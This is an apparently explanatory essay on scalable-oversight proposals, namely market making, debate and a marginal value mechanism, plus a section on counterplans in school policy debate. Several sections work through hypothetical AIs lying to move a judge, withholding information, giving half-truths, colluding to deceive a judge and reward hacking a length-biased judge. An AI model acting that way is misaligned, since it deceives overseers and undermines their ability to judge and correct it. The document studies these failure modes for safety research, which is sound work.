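A myopic adversary will still lie if a false claim about floods would move the forecast more than any true one. To deal with this, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate, but has the adversary question an earlier copy of itself and show that its answers are inconsistent. The judge would then disregard the lie, so the forecast moves back and the adversary is rewarded for exposing its own lie. Once the predictor has learned that lies get caught, it stops reacting to them, so lying no longer earns the adversary a reward.

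That works only if the judge keeps listening. One commenter imagined a first statement so manipulative that the judge changes their mind and then refuses to read anything else. The forecast would immediately settle on a wrong answer. The commenter later added that debate has the same weakness. In market making, however, a settled forecast is also the signal to stop.

### Why people use only the predictor

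When training ends, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. The adversary is good at finding things the predictor hasn't taken into account, but the predictor keeps learning them. Near the end, nothing the adversary can say changes the forecast, so every statement earns it the same reward. Hubinger expects the adversary to be of little use by then.

The trained system therefore answers the town council with "plan A" and doesn't mention floods or a site upstream. If the council asked a yes-or-no question, it would get only a number. To learn what they are giving up, council members have to ask the predictor a second question, such as what the judge would think of building somewhere else, and they may not think to ask it. The 2018 debate proposal has the same drawback.

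### Market making compared with a binding counterproposal

| | Binding counterproposal | Market making |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives that can appear | One rival to the opening plan | Any number, if mentioning them moves the forecast |
| Who has to defend them | The challenger, until the debate ends | Nobody |
| What the judge does | Compares two plans | Reads all the statements and reaches a conclusion unaided |
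| What earns the second AI its reward | The judge prefers its plan | The forecast moves, in any direction |
| What people use after training | The opening plan of a trained debater | The predictor's forecast |

Hubinger's main argument for market making is that it should find what the judge would believe after hearing the case for every potentially convincing position. He says that debate covers only the two most convincing positions, because there are only two debaters. In the discussion under his post, he repeated that this difference probably makes the market-making result better, but added, "I don't believe that very strongly."

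He has a point about single debates. If the council held one debate and the AIs named A and B, nobody would have a reason to bring up plan C. His point is weaker when applied to training, because a debater that could win with plan C should eventually learn to name it, as in the two-round proof.

Market making and debate can lead to different choices when the judge's ranking depends on how much they have heard. In the vacation example, Hawaii had six favourable facts but each debater had only three statements, so Bali beat it by 7 to 6. Market making doesn't divide the transcript between two sides. If the adversary can put all six facts about Hawaii into one statement, the forecast moves to Hawaii and stays there, and the traveller gets the best vacation.

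Suppose that a statement has room for only three facts, and the adversary has already moved the forecast from Alaska to Bali. Three facts about Hawaii would bring Hawaii to 6, still below Bali's 7. The judge would still choose Bali and the forecast wouldn't move, so an adversary that optimizes only its next step has no incentive to start. The traveller goes to Bali, with a regret of 2. A well-trained predictor might predict that three more facts would make the judge choose Hawaii, and switch its forecast after the first three. But the predictor can only learn this from rounds in which an adversary made the whole case. A committed challenger defending Hawaii would at least have an incentive to continue, though in the 2018 game it would run out of statements.

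The adversary's myopia stops it from holding back information but also discourages it from making a long case. So unless statements can be long, market making shares debate's bias towards plans that are quick to explain.

Moving the forecast also doesn't necessarily improve the decision. The adversary gets the same reward for pushing the judge towards a bad plan as towards a good one, and later statements have to undo any damage. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) generalises market making by rewarding each AI for the value its information adds to the decision.

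### Shah's objection: the judge has a harder job

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, liked the idea's simplicity but thought it made the judge's task too hard. The judge in a debate only has to say which of two arguments is better, while the judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from many statements, with no reason to trust the AI that wrote them.

His example is adding up a long list of numbers when each argument can refer to only two numbers and their sum. Suppose the list is 4, 9, 2, 7, 5, 1, 8 and 6, which adds up to 42, and Alice falsely says 45. When Bob disputes this, Alice has to split the list in half, and says that the first four numbers add up to 22 and the last four to 23. Bob knows that the last four add up to 20, so it disputes that half. Alice splits it into 5 + 1 = 6 and 8 + 6 = 17. Bob disputes the second sum, and the judge adds 8 and 6, gets 14,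 and rules against Alice. The judge never had to add up the whole list, because Bob would have disputed any other false claim.

The market-making judge can't use this shortcut. If the adversary says that the first four numbers make 22, the judge can't check that with one addition, and there is nobody whose silence would confirm it. The judge needs to see all seven additions. For 1,024 numbers, the debate takes about ten steps, while the market-making transcript needs 1,023 additions.

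Shah said that, in terms of complexity classes, debate corresponds to PSPACE and market making only to NP, where one AI supplies an answer and the judge checks it. Market making would then add little to what the judge could do with one honest and capable assistant. Shah argued that it would answer fewer questions than debate if the transcripts were the same length, and would take more resources to train if its transcripts were much longer.

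The objection also applies to plans. A transcript might mention twelve possible bridges and thirty problems with them. The judge then sees all the options, as Hubinger wanted, but has to work out the best one without help. In a debate, the judge sees only two of those bridges but is more likely to choose correctly between them.

### Hubinger's reply: let the adversary quote the predictor

Hubinger called this a very good point and proposed a workaround in which the adversary can cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument about the sum of a list. For a list with one number, the argument is that the sum is that number. For a longer list, the argument is that the total is x + y, because the predictor gives x for the first half and y for the second.

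If the predictor answers 45 in the eight-number example, the adversary can point out that the predictor itself gives 22 for the first four numbers and 20 for the last four, and 22 + 20 = 42. The judge checks that one addition and switches to 42, so the predictor loses. The predictor could protect 45 by giving 23 for the last four, but the adversary could then attack 23 in the same way by quoting the predictor's answers for 5 + 1 and 8 + 6. This continues down to single numbers, which the judge can read directly. A predictor that no argument can exploit must therefore be right about every list, however long, and one statement is always enough to correct a predictor that is wrong.

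*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) proves that market making can answer every question in EXP if the judge can carry out any fast computation and both AIs are optimal. EXP is the class of questions that a program can solve in exponential time, and it contains all of PSPACE. If the texts can also include pointers to other texts of any length, market making can answer every question that any program can settle.

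These proofs show what would happen with optimal AIs, not that the judge could verify the answers. One commenter objected that nobody can build machines that play optimally on problems this hard, so the proofs can't establish that a trained system is safe. Another replied that knowing what a method would do at the optimum is still useful, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it provably works given unlimited data.

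Shah was concerned about early training, when the predictor often answers the smaller questions wrong but the judge treats its answers as correct. The adversary can quote a wrong answer, and the judge's verdict then trains the predictor to repeat the mistake. Another commenter added that a longer chain of smaller questions is more likely to contain an error.

### Arguments that go in a circle

Errors can also support each other. Shah's example uses two false claims, 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. The adversary can justify the first by saying that the predictor gives 8 for 2 + 5, and justify the second by saying that the predictor gives 2 for 8 − 5. A judge who can check the algebra but not the sums would find both arguments valid. (A human can do these sums, of course, but Shah asked readers to imagine much longer equations.)

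The list of numbers avoids this because each half is shorter than the whole, so the argument must eventually reach single numbers. Hubinger thought a judge could in principle insist on smaller questions for any claim a computer can settle. Shah answered that real judges won't know how. Another commenter suggested that training would tend to get easy cases right first and that correct answers would then spread to harder ones, but agreed that this is less natural outside computation, where it may not be obvious which case is simpler.

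Plans are mostly like that. The adversary could say that the upstream site is safe because the predictor expects the engineers to approve it, and that the engineers will approve it because the predictor expects the site to be safe. Neither question is smaller than the other. In a debate, an opponent can point out the circle if it fits in the transcript. In market making, the adversary would have to point out its own circle in a later round. It would have a reason to if doing so moved the forecast, and Shah allowed that some other argument may nearly always break a cycle. He and Hubinger both said they wanted to see experiments.

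### Forecasts that never settle

The procedure is supposed to end when the forecast stops changing. Shah gave an example in which the forecast might not settle, or might settle at the wrong value.

Suppose someone tosses 1,000 coins, 600 land heads, and the judge is asked how many heads there are. Both AIs can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. The judge counts the heads they have seen and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads, so their estimate starts at 500. The transcript has room for ten statements. If the adversary reveals one random coin in each statement, each coin moves the estimate up or down by half a head. After six heads and four tails, the estimate is 501, while the right answer is 600.

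The adversary earns a reward for every coin it reveals, because the predictor can't anticipate which coin comes next. If the transcript had room for every coin and the adversary always revealed them all, the predictor would learn to predict 600 at the start, and the adversary would never earn anything. So an adversary might do better by sometimes revealing a random coin and sometimes revealing nothing, which keeps the predictor uncertain and leaves the adversary something to gain on each round.

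Hubinger replied that an adversary like this isn't myopic in his sense, because it takes into account how its own habits have shaped what the predictor learned. A myopic adversary would treat the predictor as fixed and say whatever changes its prediction most right now. Shah wasn't sure that any training method would produce such an adversary, since training reinforces whatever has earned a reward, and withholding coins does earn one. He had more confidence in debate because it is a zero-sum game, for which one can prove that self-play approaches an equilibrium. Market making isn't strictly a game, because the adversary's statements affect the situations it will face later, and its reward doesn't count those effects. Hubinger agreed that his method needed an extra constraint and that nobody knew whether the ones he had suggested would work.

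Shah's argument seems stronger. Hubinger's definition of myopia excludes the bad strategy, but it describes the adversary he wants without showing how to get it.

The judge can also prevent a stable forecast if, for every answer, the adversary can say something that makes the judge give a different one. Shah imagined an adversary that says it picked two numbers at random from a list of 100, got 20 and 30, and therefore estimates that the list adds up to 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger responded that a misleading argument no longer benefits the adversary if another argument can undo it. This is true only if the second argument fits into the transcript and the judge accepts it.

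Some questions take too long for the judge to settle. A commenter asked what would happen if someone in 1690 had used the method to ask whether liberal democracy is a good idea, given that people have argued about it ever since. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast what the judge thinks at that point, which may depend mostly on the judge's initial beliefs. Hubinger intended training to continue until the forecast settles. But he couldn't say what a trained predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any it had seen, and he guessed that scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model. Large, unusual decisions probably take the longest to settle, and they are also where passing up a better option does the most harm.

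### Experiments with language models

The first attempts to run the scheme did not train the models. Holmes's course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), for example, used freely available language models in both roles but did not implement the steps in which they would learn from their scores.

The most extensive test is in *From Competition to Coordination* by Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), who also prompted existing models rather than training them. One copy of a model, the predictor (which they call the market maker), reads a question and gives a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. A second copy, the trader, sees all this and writes one sentence meant to move the number as far as possible "without making up information". The predictor reads the trader's arguments and answers again.

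The process stops after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three numbers are close together:

max(pₜ₋₂, pₜ₋₁, pₜ) − min(pₜ₋₂, pₜ₋₁, pₜ) ≤ 0.2.

This definition of settling is loose. The sequence 0.45, 0.60, 0.48 meets it, even though the predictor's answer goes from no to yes and back to no.

Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the last judgment with that of the first. They tested 16 models on five question sets, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas from online forums (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and basic moral intuitions and fairness (two parts of the ETHICS collection). The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

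| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(For GPT on the justice questions, Gho and colleagues print an average of −1.0, but the results they list for the five models average −0.3.)

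The Qwen models improved by far the most, especially the mid-sized ones. The 8-billion-parameter version improved by 11 to 18 points on every test, and the 14-billion-parameter version improved by 20 points on the justice questions. The averages for the other model families combine widely varying results. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes mainly from its largest model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by an average of about 1 point. OpenAI's two open-weight models each got worse on four of the five tests. Across all models and tests, accuracy fell in 22 of 80 cases.

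Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because small ones can't make good use of the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen results roughly fit this pattern, but the largest Llama model doesn't.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the adversary, because a model that answers a question several times and reads its earlier reasoning might improve without one. Gho and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would be to ask the predictor to reconsider up to ten times with no trader.

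They also say that market making beat debate by up to 8% in accuracy. But they don't describe the debates or include a table of results, and they mention in their conclusion that debate showed larger relative gains in some configurations. So this comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

The experiments also differ from Hubinger's proposal. There is no separate judge, so the predictor revises its own opinion instead of forecasting someone else's. The same model plays both roles, so the trader usually knows nothing the predictor doesn't. Gho and colleagues list the identical models as a limitation, along with their assumption that both act in good faith. They trained no models, so the disputes over myopia, circular arguments and forecasts that never settle remain untested.

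Every question in the experiments also has only two possible answers. One sample question is whether it was morally wrong to wash the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The trader can argue for yes or no but has no third option to mention, so the experiments don't test whether market making finds alternatives that a debate between two plans would leave out.

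## Rewarding each AI for how much it improves the decision

Market making rewards an AI for moving a forecast, whether or not the move helps anyone. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh propose a marginal value mechanism, which instead rewards each AI by how much its message improved the judge's decision. They present it as a way to extend market making from forecasts to choices between actions.

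### Working out the reward

Copies of a single AI speak one after another, and each copy writes one message. The judge notes which plan they would choose before hearing anything, and again after each message. Call these choices d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, and let pₙ be the price of the nth message, meaning what it cost to produce. If v is the value of a plan, as before, the nth message is worth

v(dₙ) − v(dₙ₋₁) − pₙ.

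A message that leaves the judge's choice unchanged is worth nothing, or less than nothing if it cost something to produce.

The difficulty is that nobody can look up v. Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, studied a similar payment for forecasters, who each earn the improvement that their information made to a shared forecast. The event then happens or doesn't, and that settles the scores. But a town that builds one bridge never learns how the other would have turned out. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore use the judge's own estimate, made after reading everything:

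reward for message n = E[v(dₙ) − v(dₙ₋₁) | all messages] − pₙ,

where E[… | all messages] is what the judge expects, given all the messages.

Suppose the messages about the town council's bridge carry no penalty, and the judge ends up valuing the old site at 6 and the upstream site at 1 because of the floods. The copy that proposed building upstream moved the judge from the old site to the upstream one, so it gets −5. The copy that mentioned the floods moved the judge back and gets +5. Under the commitment rule, a copy that names a plan has to keep defending it. Here it doesn't, but it gets a negative reward if the plan turns out to be worse than the one it replaced.

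The rewards add up to the value of the judge's last choice, minus both the value of their first choice and the prices. Here they add up to zero because the council's last choice was the same as its first.

Hubinger wanted his adversary to be myopic so that it wouldn't save information for later rounds. A copy that speaks only once has no later round to save information for. Foresight is useful here because a copy that can predict later copies' replies will avoid claims they would refute.

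### Raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a choice between three dinners to criticize a different method, in which a buyer purchases information in stages. The buyer can buy a fact to help decide which other facts to buy, but can't use that fact in the final decision. So a buyer who knows that raw legumes are toxic settles for rice, because the fact that boiling removes the toxins was available only at the earlier stage.

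The same dinners show how the marginal value mechanism can reveal a forgone alternative. The paper says only that boiled legumes are better than rice and that raw legumes are far worse than both. This illustration assumes that boiled legumes are really worth 7, rice 4 and raw legumes −10, and that sending messages carries no penalty.

| Latest message | Raw legumes, judge's estimate | Rice | Boiled legumes | Judge's choice | Reward for the message |
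|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 4 | 6 | Raw legumes | |
| Legumes are toxic | −10 | 4 | −10 | Rice | 4 − (−10) = 14 |
| Boiling removes the toxins | −10 | 4 | 7 | Boiled legumes | 7 − 4 = 3 |

With only the warning, the judge avoids being poisoned but eats rice, with a regret of 3. The next copy earns that 3 by naming the third option, boiled legumes. A copy that knows both facts should put them in one message, which moves the judge from raw to boiled legumes and earns 7 − (−10) = 17.

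The warning gets most of the reward here, even though it is only a critique, because the original plan was so bad. In the software company example, the sales plan had no flaw to report, so a critic would earn nothing, while a copy that named the bank deal would earn 15 − 7 = 8, in millions of dollars.

An option can stay hidden if finding it takes too much away from a copy's payoff. If finding out about boiling took away more than 3, no copy would do it, and the judge would eat rice.

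### Half-truths and the last speaker

The reward has to come at the end because a half-truth can look more valuable than the whole truth. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with a forecast. To adapt their example to the old bridge, suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge will have to close this winter. An AI knows that inspectors found cracks, which would raise the estimate to 40%. It also knows that the cracks have been there for decades, which would then lower the estimate to 20%.

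A standard way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the judge rewards the AI immediately, mentioning only the cracks earns an expected 0.31, and telling the whole story earns 0.04. The AI therefore keeps quiet about the age of the cracks. (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh work out the gain only for the case where the event happens, but the half-truth wins there too.)

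Suppose a second copy speaks before the judge hands out rewards. It mentions the age of the cracks, which lowers the judge's estimate to 20% and earns the second copy 0.09. Judged against that 20%, the first copy made the forecast worse by moving it from 10% to 40%, so it gets −0.05, which is less than it would have earned by telling the whole story.

This works only if someone might still reply. If everyone knows the discussion ends after five messages, the fifth copy can safely tell a half-truth, because its reward depends on the judge's immediate impression.

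A fixed number of speakers causes another problem because this game, unlike debate, isn't zero-sum. The total reward is how much the judge believes the decision has improved, so the speakers can raise it together by deceiving the judge. Suppose the judge planned to eat rice, worth 4, but every speaker says that a useless herb is worth 50. If the judge believes them, they share a reward of 46. An additional speaker could earn 4 by showing that the herb is useless and sending the judge back to rice, and the total reward for the other speakers would then fall to −4.

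Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore set no limit on the number of speakers. The discussion ends when a copy expects to earn less by saying anything than by staying silent. This should discourage collusion, unless the copies care about each other's rewards and all stay silent about the herb.

Every discussion has to stop somewhere, and *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes stopping at random. People forecast one after another, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast. If that chance is 10%, the market lasts for ten forecasts on average. Forecasters are paid for how much they improved on the previous forecast, judged against the final one, except that the last few get a flat fee.

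Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if the forecasters' pieces of information are independent of each other given the true answer. That isn't true of copies of one AI, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Random stopping would still keep a copy from knowing that it is safe from correction. The flat fee removes the reason to mislead, but also the reason to put effort into the last few messages.

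### Messages that nobody can profitably answer

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe what the copies would say at equilibrium. They say that one message extends another if adding it would earn a positive reward, as judged right after it. (The printed definition also allows a reward of exactly zero, but then silence would extend every message and the definition would never come to an end.) A message m₁ is inextensible if

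∀ m₂ extending m₁, ∃ m₃ extending (m₁, m₂) such that (m₁, m₂, m₃) is inextensible.

A message is inextensible if, whenever someone has a profitable reply to it, someone else has a profitable answer to that reply, and the same is true of any profitable reply to that answer. A message with no profitable replies is also inextensible.

Under their theorem, at equilibrium the first copy gives an inextensible message and every later copy stays silent. If there are several inextensible messages, the first copy picks the one the judge values most on hearing it. In the dinner example, the first copy recommends boiled legumes, explains why, and earns 17, and the later copies have nothing to add. The warning alone wouldn't be inextensible, because a reply about boiling earns 3 and has no answer.

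The result makes sense if the first copy can say everything that later copies would have said and collect their rewards too. For that, the copies must all know the same things, a message must be able to contain several facts, and the penalty for a combined message must equal the sum of the penalties for separate ones. Staying silent must carry no penalty, and the discussion must end, because the proof works backwards from the end. The judge must also update their beliefs perfectly, which includes knowing how far to trust an AI's claims.

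The theorem can fail if messages are short. Suppose each message has room for one fact, either that raw legumes contain poisonous lectins or that boiling destroys lectins. The judge has never heard of lectins, so the fact about boiling means nothing on its own. The first copy should give the warning and earn 14, and the next should mention boiling and earn 3. But the theorem predicts that everyone stays silent and the judge eats raw legumes. Silence is inextensible because the only profitable reply to it is the warning, which has a profitable answer in the fact about boiling. The warning isn't inextensible, since that answer has no profitable answer of its own.

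The definition treats every profitable reply as a refutation, but the fact about boiling improves on the warning without making the warning less valuable. The mistake appears only when there are at least three plans, because with two, a reply that changes the judge's choice has to reverse it. This is a serious gap in a theory meant to cover choices among many actions, though allowing longer messages closes it in this example.

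Short messages can also hide the best plan, as they did for the traveller in market making. If a message has room for only three of the six facts about Hawaii, the first message doesn't change the choice of Bali and earns nothing. The next copy could give the other three facts and earn 9 − 7 = 2, but if sending a message carries any penalty, no copy will send the first one.

AIs that know different things may hold back information. Suppose one AI knows only that lectins are poisonous and another knows only that boiling destroys them. The warning earns 14 if it comes first but 17 if it comes second, and the fact about boiling earns nothing if it comes first but 3 if it comes second, so both AIs would rather speak second. Chen and Waggoner (2017) prove in *Informational Substitutes* that traders in a prediction market delay revealing their information for as long as possible when it is worth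 more together than separately, and rush to reveal it when each piece makes the others less valuable. Copies of one AI avoid the problem, but an overseer who used AIs from different companies to get more varied plans might bring it back.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiments with the marginal value mechanism. A test seems feasible, because Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery had already released software for comparing oversight methods and tried it on debate (*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, 2025).

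### When the right plan costs too much to defend

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their mechanism doesn't always lead to the best choice. In their counterexample, the judge can keep the current plan or switch to another, and each new fact reverses the judge's opinion.

| Facts the judge has heard | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Price of the latest fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | |
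| Fact 1 | 0 | 1 | Cheap |
| Facts 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | Cheap |
| Facts 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

Switching is the right choice for someone who knows everything. But if one copy revealed fact 1, another would reply with fact 2 and earn about 1, leaving the first copy with about −1. Revealing fact 3 would restore the right answer but earn 1 − 100 = −99, so no copy would reveal it. The first copy anticipates this and says nothing, so the judge keeps the current plan without learning that switching was worth considering.

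Refusing to spend 100 to gain 1 is sensible. But the judge would have chosen correctly, and spent almost nothing, after hearing fact 1 alone. The rebuttal, which also takes little spending, prevents that.

The outcome depends on whether the better plan's advantage exceeds the cost of defending it. The software company's price rise was worth $9 million and the bank deal $15 million, so the bank deal's advantage was $6 million. Suppose a copy could object that customers won't buy software through a bank. The objection is wrong, but only a pilot with one bank would disprove it.

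If the pilot costs $4 million, a copy that ran it to defend the bank deal would earn 6 − 4 = 2, so the defence would be worthwhile. A copy thinking of objecting can foresee this and expects to get −6 once the pilot proves it wrong, so it doesn't object. The company then signs the bank deal without anyone running the pilot.

If the pilot costs $10 million, a copy that ran it would lose $4 million, so the objection goes unanswered. The company then chooses the price rise, with a regret of $6 million. The price rise is the worse plan, but it wins because defending it costs almost nothing.

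A copy can also combine objections. Suppose there are two misleading objections, and answering each takes its own $4 million pilot. Either one alone would be worth answering, but if a copy raises both in one message, the defence costs $8 million and earns only $6 million, so the bank deal loses. The ability to combine facts, which let the first copy give a complete case for boiled legumes, also lets a critic make a good plan too expensive to defend.

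Regret is smaller than the cost of defence in each of these examples. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that, in general, the judge's loss can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the correct information. They haven't yet, and even if they do, the limit would be high for unusual plans, which often need expensive evidence. In their own counterexample, the limit would be 100, while the judge loses only 1.

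*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in debate. With little computation, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that its honest opponent can't find the flaw, even if both know there is one. In the paper's remedy, one AI splits up the claim and the other gives each part a probability of being true. The first AI must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong, so if neither AI can find the flaw, the argument fails. But the method also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions would change if the probabilities changed slightly. A new plan could therefore lose if the case for it is sound but sensitive in this way.

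Li and colleagues show how fast the work of checking such a case can grow. In their protocol, finding a flaw in an argument with d layers of claims takes roughly ρᵈ questions to the human judge, where ρ measures how easily errors in the smaller claims could overturn the larger one. ρ is 4 for the claim that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, and 50 for the claim that 50 out of 99 do. With five layers of such claims, the judge would have to answer about 1,000 questions when ρ is 4 and more than 300 million when ρ is 50. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and reading the answers.

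Overseers can discourage low-effort objections, but doing so also makes a plan harder to defend. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that without a word limit the critic soon won on almost every prompt, because its critiques grew longer and the judge favored long text. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself clearly. A penalty for each word under the marginal value mechanism would probably have a similar effect, discouraging padding but also making a plan harder to defend if its advantages take a long time to explain.

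## Counterplans in competitive policy debate

School and college students in the United States have argued about rival plans for decades in a contest called policy debate. Each season has a resolution, such as the 2007–2008 high school resolution that the US government should give Sub-Saharan Africa much more help with public health. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan that fits the resolution, the negative team argues against it, and a judge picks the winner. Both teams may assume that the government would adopt the policy they propose, a convention called fiat.

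The negative can defend the status quo or offer a counterplan. Edwards's teaching slides, *Counterplans in Policy Debate*, define a counterplan as a policy that competes with the affirmative's plan and is better on balance. The affirmative is therefore a proposer, and a negative team with a counterplan is a challenger.

### When a rival plan counts

A counterplan competes with the plan only if adopting the plan means giving up the counterplan. In *Counterplan Permutations*, Cheshier compares this to the opportunity cost of a summer vacation, which includes the wages from the summer job you could have taken instead. In an example from the University of Georgia's *Theory of Intrinsicness*, the plan commits the United States never to use nuclear weapons first, and the counterplan funds space exploration. Space exploration may well deserve the money, but that is no reason to reject the plan,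 because the government can do both.

Debaters have two main ways to show that a counterplan competes with the plan. They can argue that the two are mutually exclusive, meaning that nobody could carry out both, or that the counterplan has net benefits, meaning that adopting it alone is better than adopting both. The affirmative can answer either argument with a permutation, usually "do both", which combines the plan with all or part of the counterplan.

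Edwards illustrates this with a plan to reduce US arms sales to Saudi Arabia. One counterplan keeps sales at their current level and gives more money to United Nations aid programs in Yemen. The negative can say the plan and counterplan are mutually exclusive, since the government can't both keep and reduce its sales. But sending aid doesn't require keeping the sales, and the negative has included that part only to force a choice. The affirmative replies that the government should both cut sales and send aid, which defeats the counterplan.

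Another counterplan makes continued sales conditional on Saudi support for a ceasefire in Yemen. The negative argues that an unconditional cut would bring down the Saudi monarchy and give terrorists an opening. Combining the two plans no longer helps the affirmative, because that would still include the cut.

Some invented scores show the difference:

| Policy | Less fighting | More aid | Risk to the monarchy | Total |
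|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut sales (the plan) | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Send aid | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cut sales and send aid | 6 | 5 | −2 | 9 |
| Make sales conditional | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Cut some sales and make the rest conditional | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

A judge who compared only the plan and the aid would choose the aid, 5 to 4, and miss the 9 points from doing both. Conditional sales are a reason to reject the plan, since they score 6 alone and only 4 with the plan. But a counterplan can pass this test without being the best policy. Conditional sales together with aid would score 11, and neither team has proposed that.

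Tim Hynes, then director of debate at the University of Louisville, explained the net benefits standard in a 1987 book chapter, which the debate website The 3NR republished in The 3NR's *Digging Into The Debate Theory Archives* (2021). He quotes a formula by Allan Lichtman and Daniel Rohrer, in which B and C are benefits and costs, a is the affirmative plan and c is the counterplan. The counterplan is a reason to reject the plan if

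(Ba − Ca) + (Bc − Cc) < (Bc − Cc).

Subtracting Bc − Cc from both sides leaves Ba − Ca < 0, which seems to mean only that the plan is worse than nothing. The formula makes sense if Ba and Ca are the benefit and cost the plan would add once the counterplan is in place. If conditional sales have already reduced the fighting, the cut adds no benefit and a cost of 2, for a net loss. If the government is already sending aid, the cut still adds a net benefit of 6 − 2 = 4.

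### Why debaters dropped the weaker tests

Hynes described four other standards that debaters used in the 1980s to claim that a counterplan competes.

| Standard | The negative's claim | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | The counterplan already solves the problem | Governments often run overlapping programs, and a backup can be useful |
| Philosophical | The two policies rest on conflicting principles | The US government supported tobacco growers and paid for education against smoking |
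| Resource | Both policies need the same money or people | The government can usually find other money, and seldom runs out of people |
| Artificial | The counterplan's text bans the plan | The ban creates the conflict without giving any reason for it |

Hynes argued that the first three are useful only when they turn into one of the main standards. Redundancy matters if duplication does harm, which is a question of net benefits. If two energy projects really need the same few engineers, they are mutually exclusive. Mutual exclusivity isn't enough on its own, because the negative also has to show that its policy is better.

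Permutations became popular in the mid-1980s, partly as a defense against artificial counterplans. Cheshier gives the example of a negative team that responds to a school reform plan by proposing to develop a cure for AIDS and outlaw the plan. This counterplan could win because a cure would be worth more than almost any school reform. The affirmative can answer with a permutation in which the government reforms schools and develops the cure.

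None of this literature is about AI, so its lessons for AI challengers are inferences. One is that a challenger should have to show that its alternative can't be combined with the plan, or is better without it. Otherwise it could answer the software company's sales hiring plan, which would gain $7 million, with "don't hire anyone, and renegotiate the office lease", which would save $9 million. The company should hire and renegotiate the lease, for a total gain of $16 million.

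Copying the debate rule exactly would create another problem. The negative gets no credit for its counterplan when "do both" works, so an AI challenger trained this way would have no reason to mention the lease, although the board would want to know about it. It would be better to reject the lease as an argument against the sales plan but still reward the challenger for finding a useful addition.

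The 2018 debate proposal treats combining the two plans as a forbidden switch, but policy debaters usually describe this combination, called a permutation, as a test of whether the counterplan competes with the plan, which the affirmative doesn't have to adopt. Cheshier finds this view persuasive but not conclusive, because the judge still compares the combination with the counterplan and the affirmative has to argue that the combination is better.

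Most judges require a permutation to include the whole plan and nothing from outside the two proposals. Liu's *Counterplans 101* gives the example of a plan to expand nuclear power and a counterplan to cool the planet by geoengineering. The negative prefers geoengineering because nuclear power could spread nuclear weapons. The affirmative can't answer by doing both and adding new safeguards, because the safeguards are in neither proposal. Cheshier notes that if such additions were allowed, the affirmative could repair any weakness with one that the negative couldn't anticipate.

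The Georgia article argues for relaxing the restriction when the same government could carry out the addition, since a sensible policymaker would want the improved plan. An overseer would want it too, but if an AI proposer could win by adding safeguards only after a challenger complained, it would have less reason to include them from the start. As with Hawaii in the vacation debate, the overseer could give the challenger the win and start a new debate with the improved plan.

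### Counterplans that copy most of the plan

A plan-inclusive counterplan keeps most of the plan and changes or removes the rest. In another of Liu's examples, the plan ends arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The negative proposes ending only the Saudi sales and argues that sales to the Emirates do some good. Doing both would still end the sales to the Emirates, so the counterplan competes.

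Liu, the debate director at the University of Wyoming, considers this fair because the affirmative chose every word of its plan, which is often shorter than 25 words, and should be able to defend all of them. The 3NR's *The Evolution of Plans in Policy Debate Part 5* (2021) reports that most judges on the national circuit agreed by the mid-2000s and often told losing teams to write a better plan next time.

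David Heidt, a popular judge, wrote in 2003 that he couldn't think of a reason why these counterplans were bad. By 2007 he had changed his mind, and complained that the negative could copy the whole plan, add a trivial benefit and win without knowing anything about the policy. One counterplan of the period, nicknamed "Veto Cheato", had Congress pass the affirmative's policy, the president veto it and Congress override him. The supposed benefit was a change in the president's political influence. Another adopted the same policy but announced it on a Friday afternoon, when fewer reporters would notice.

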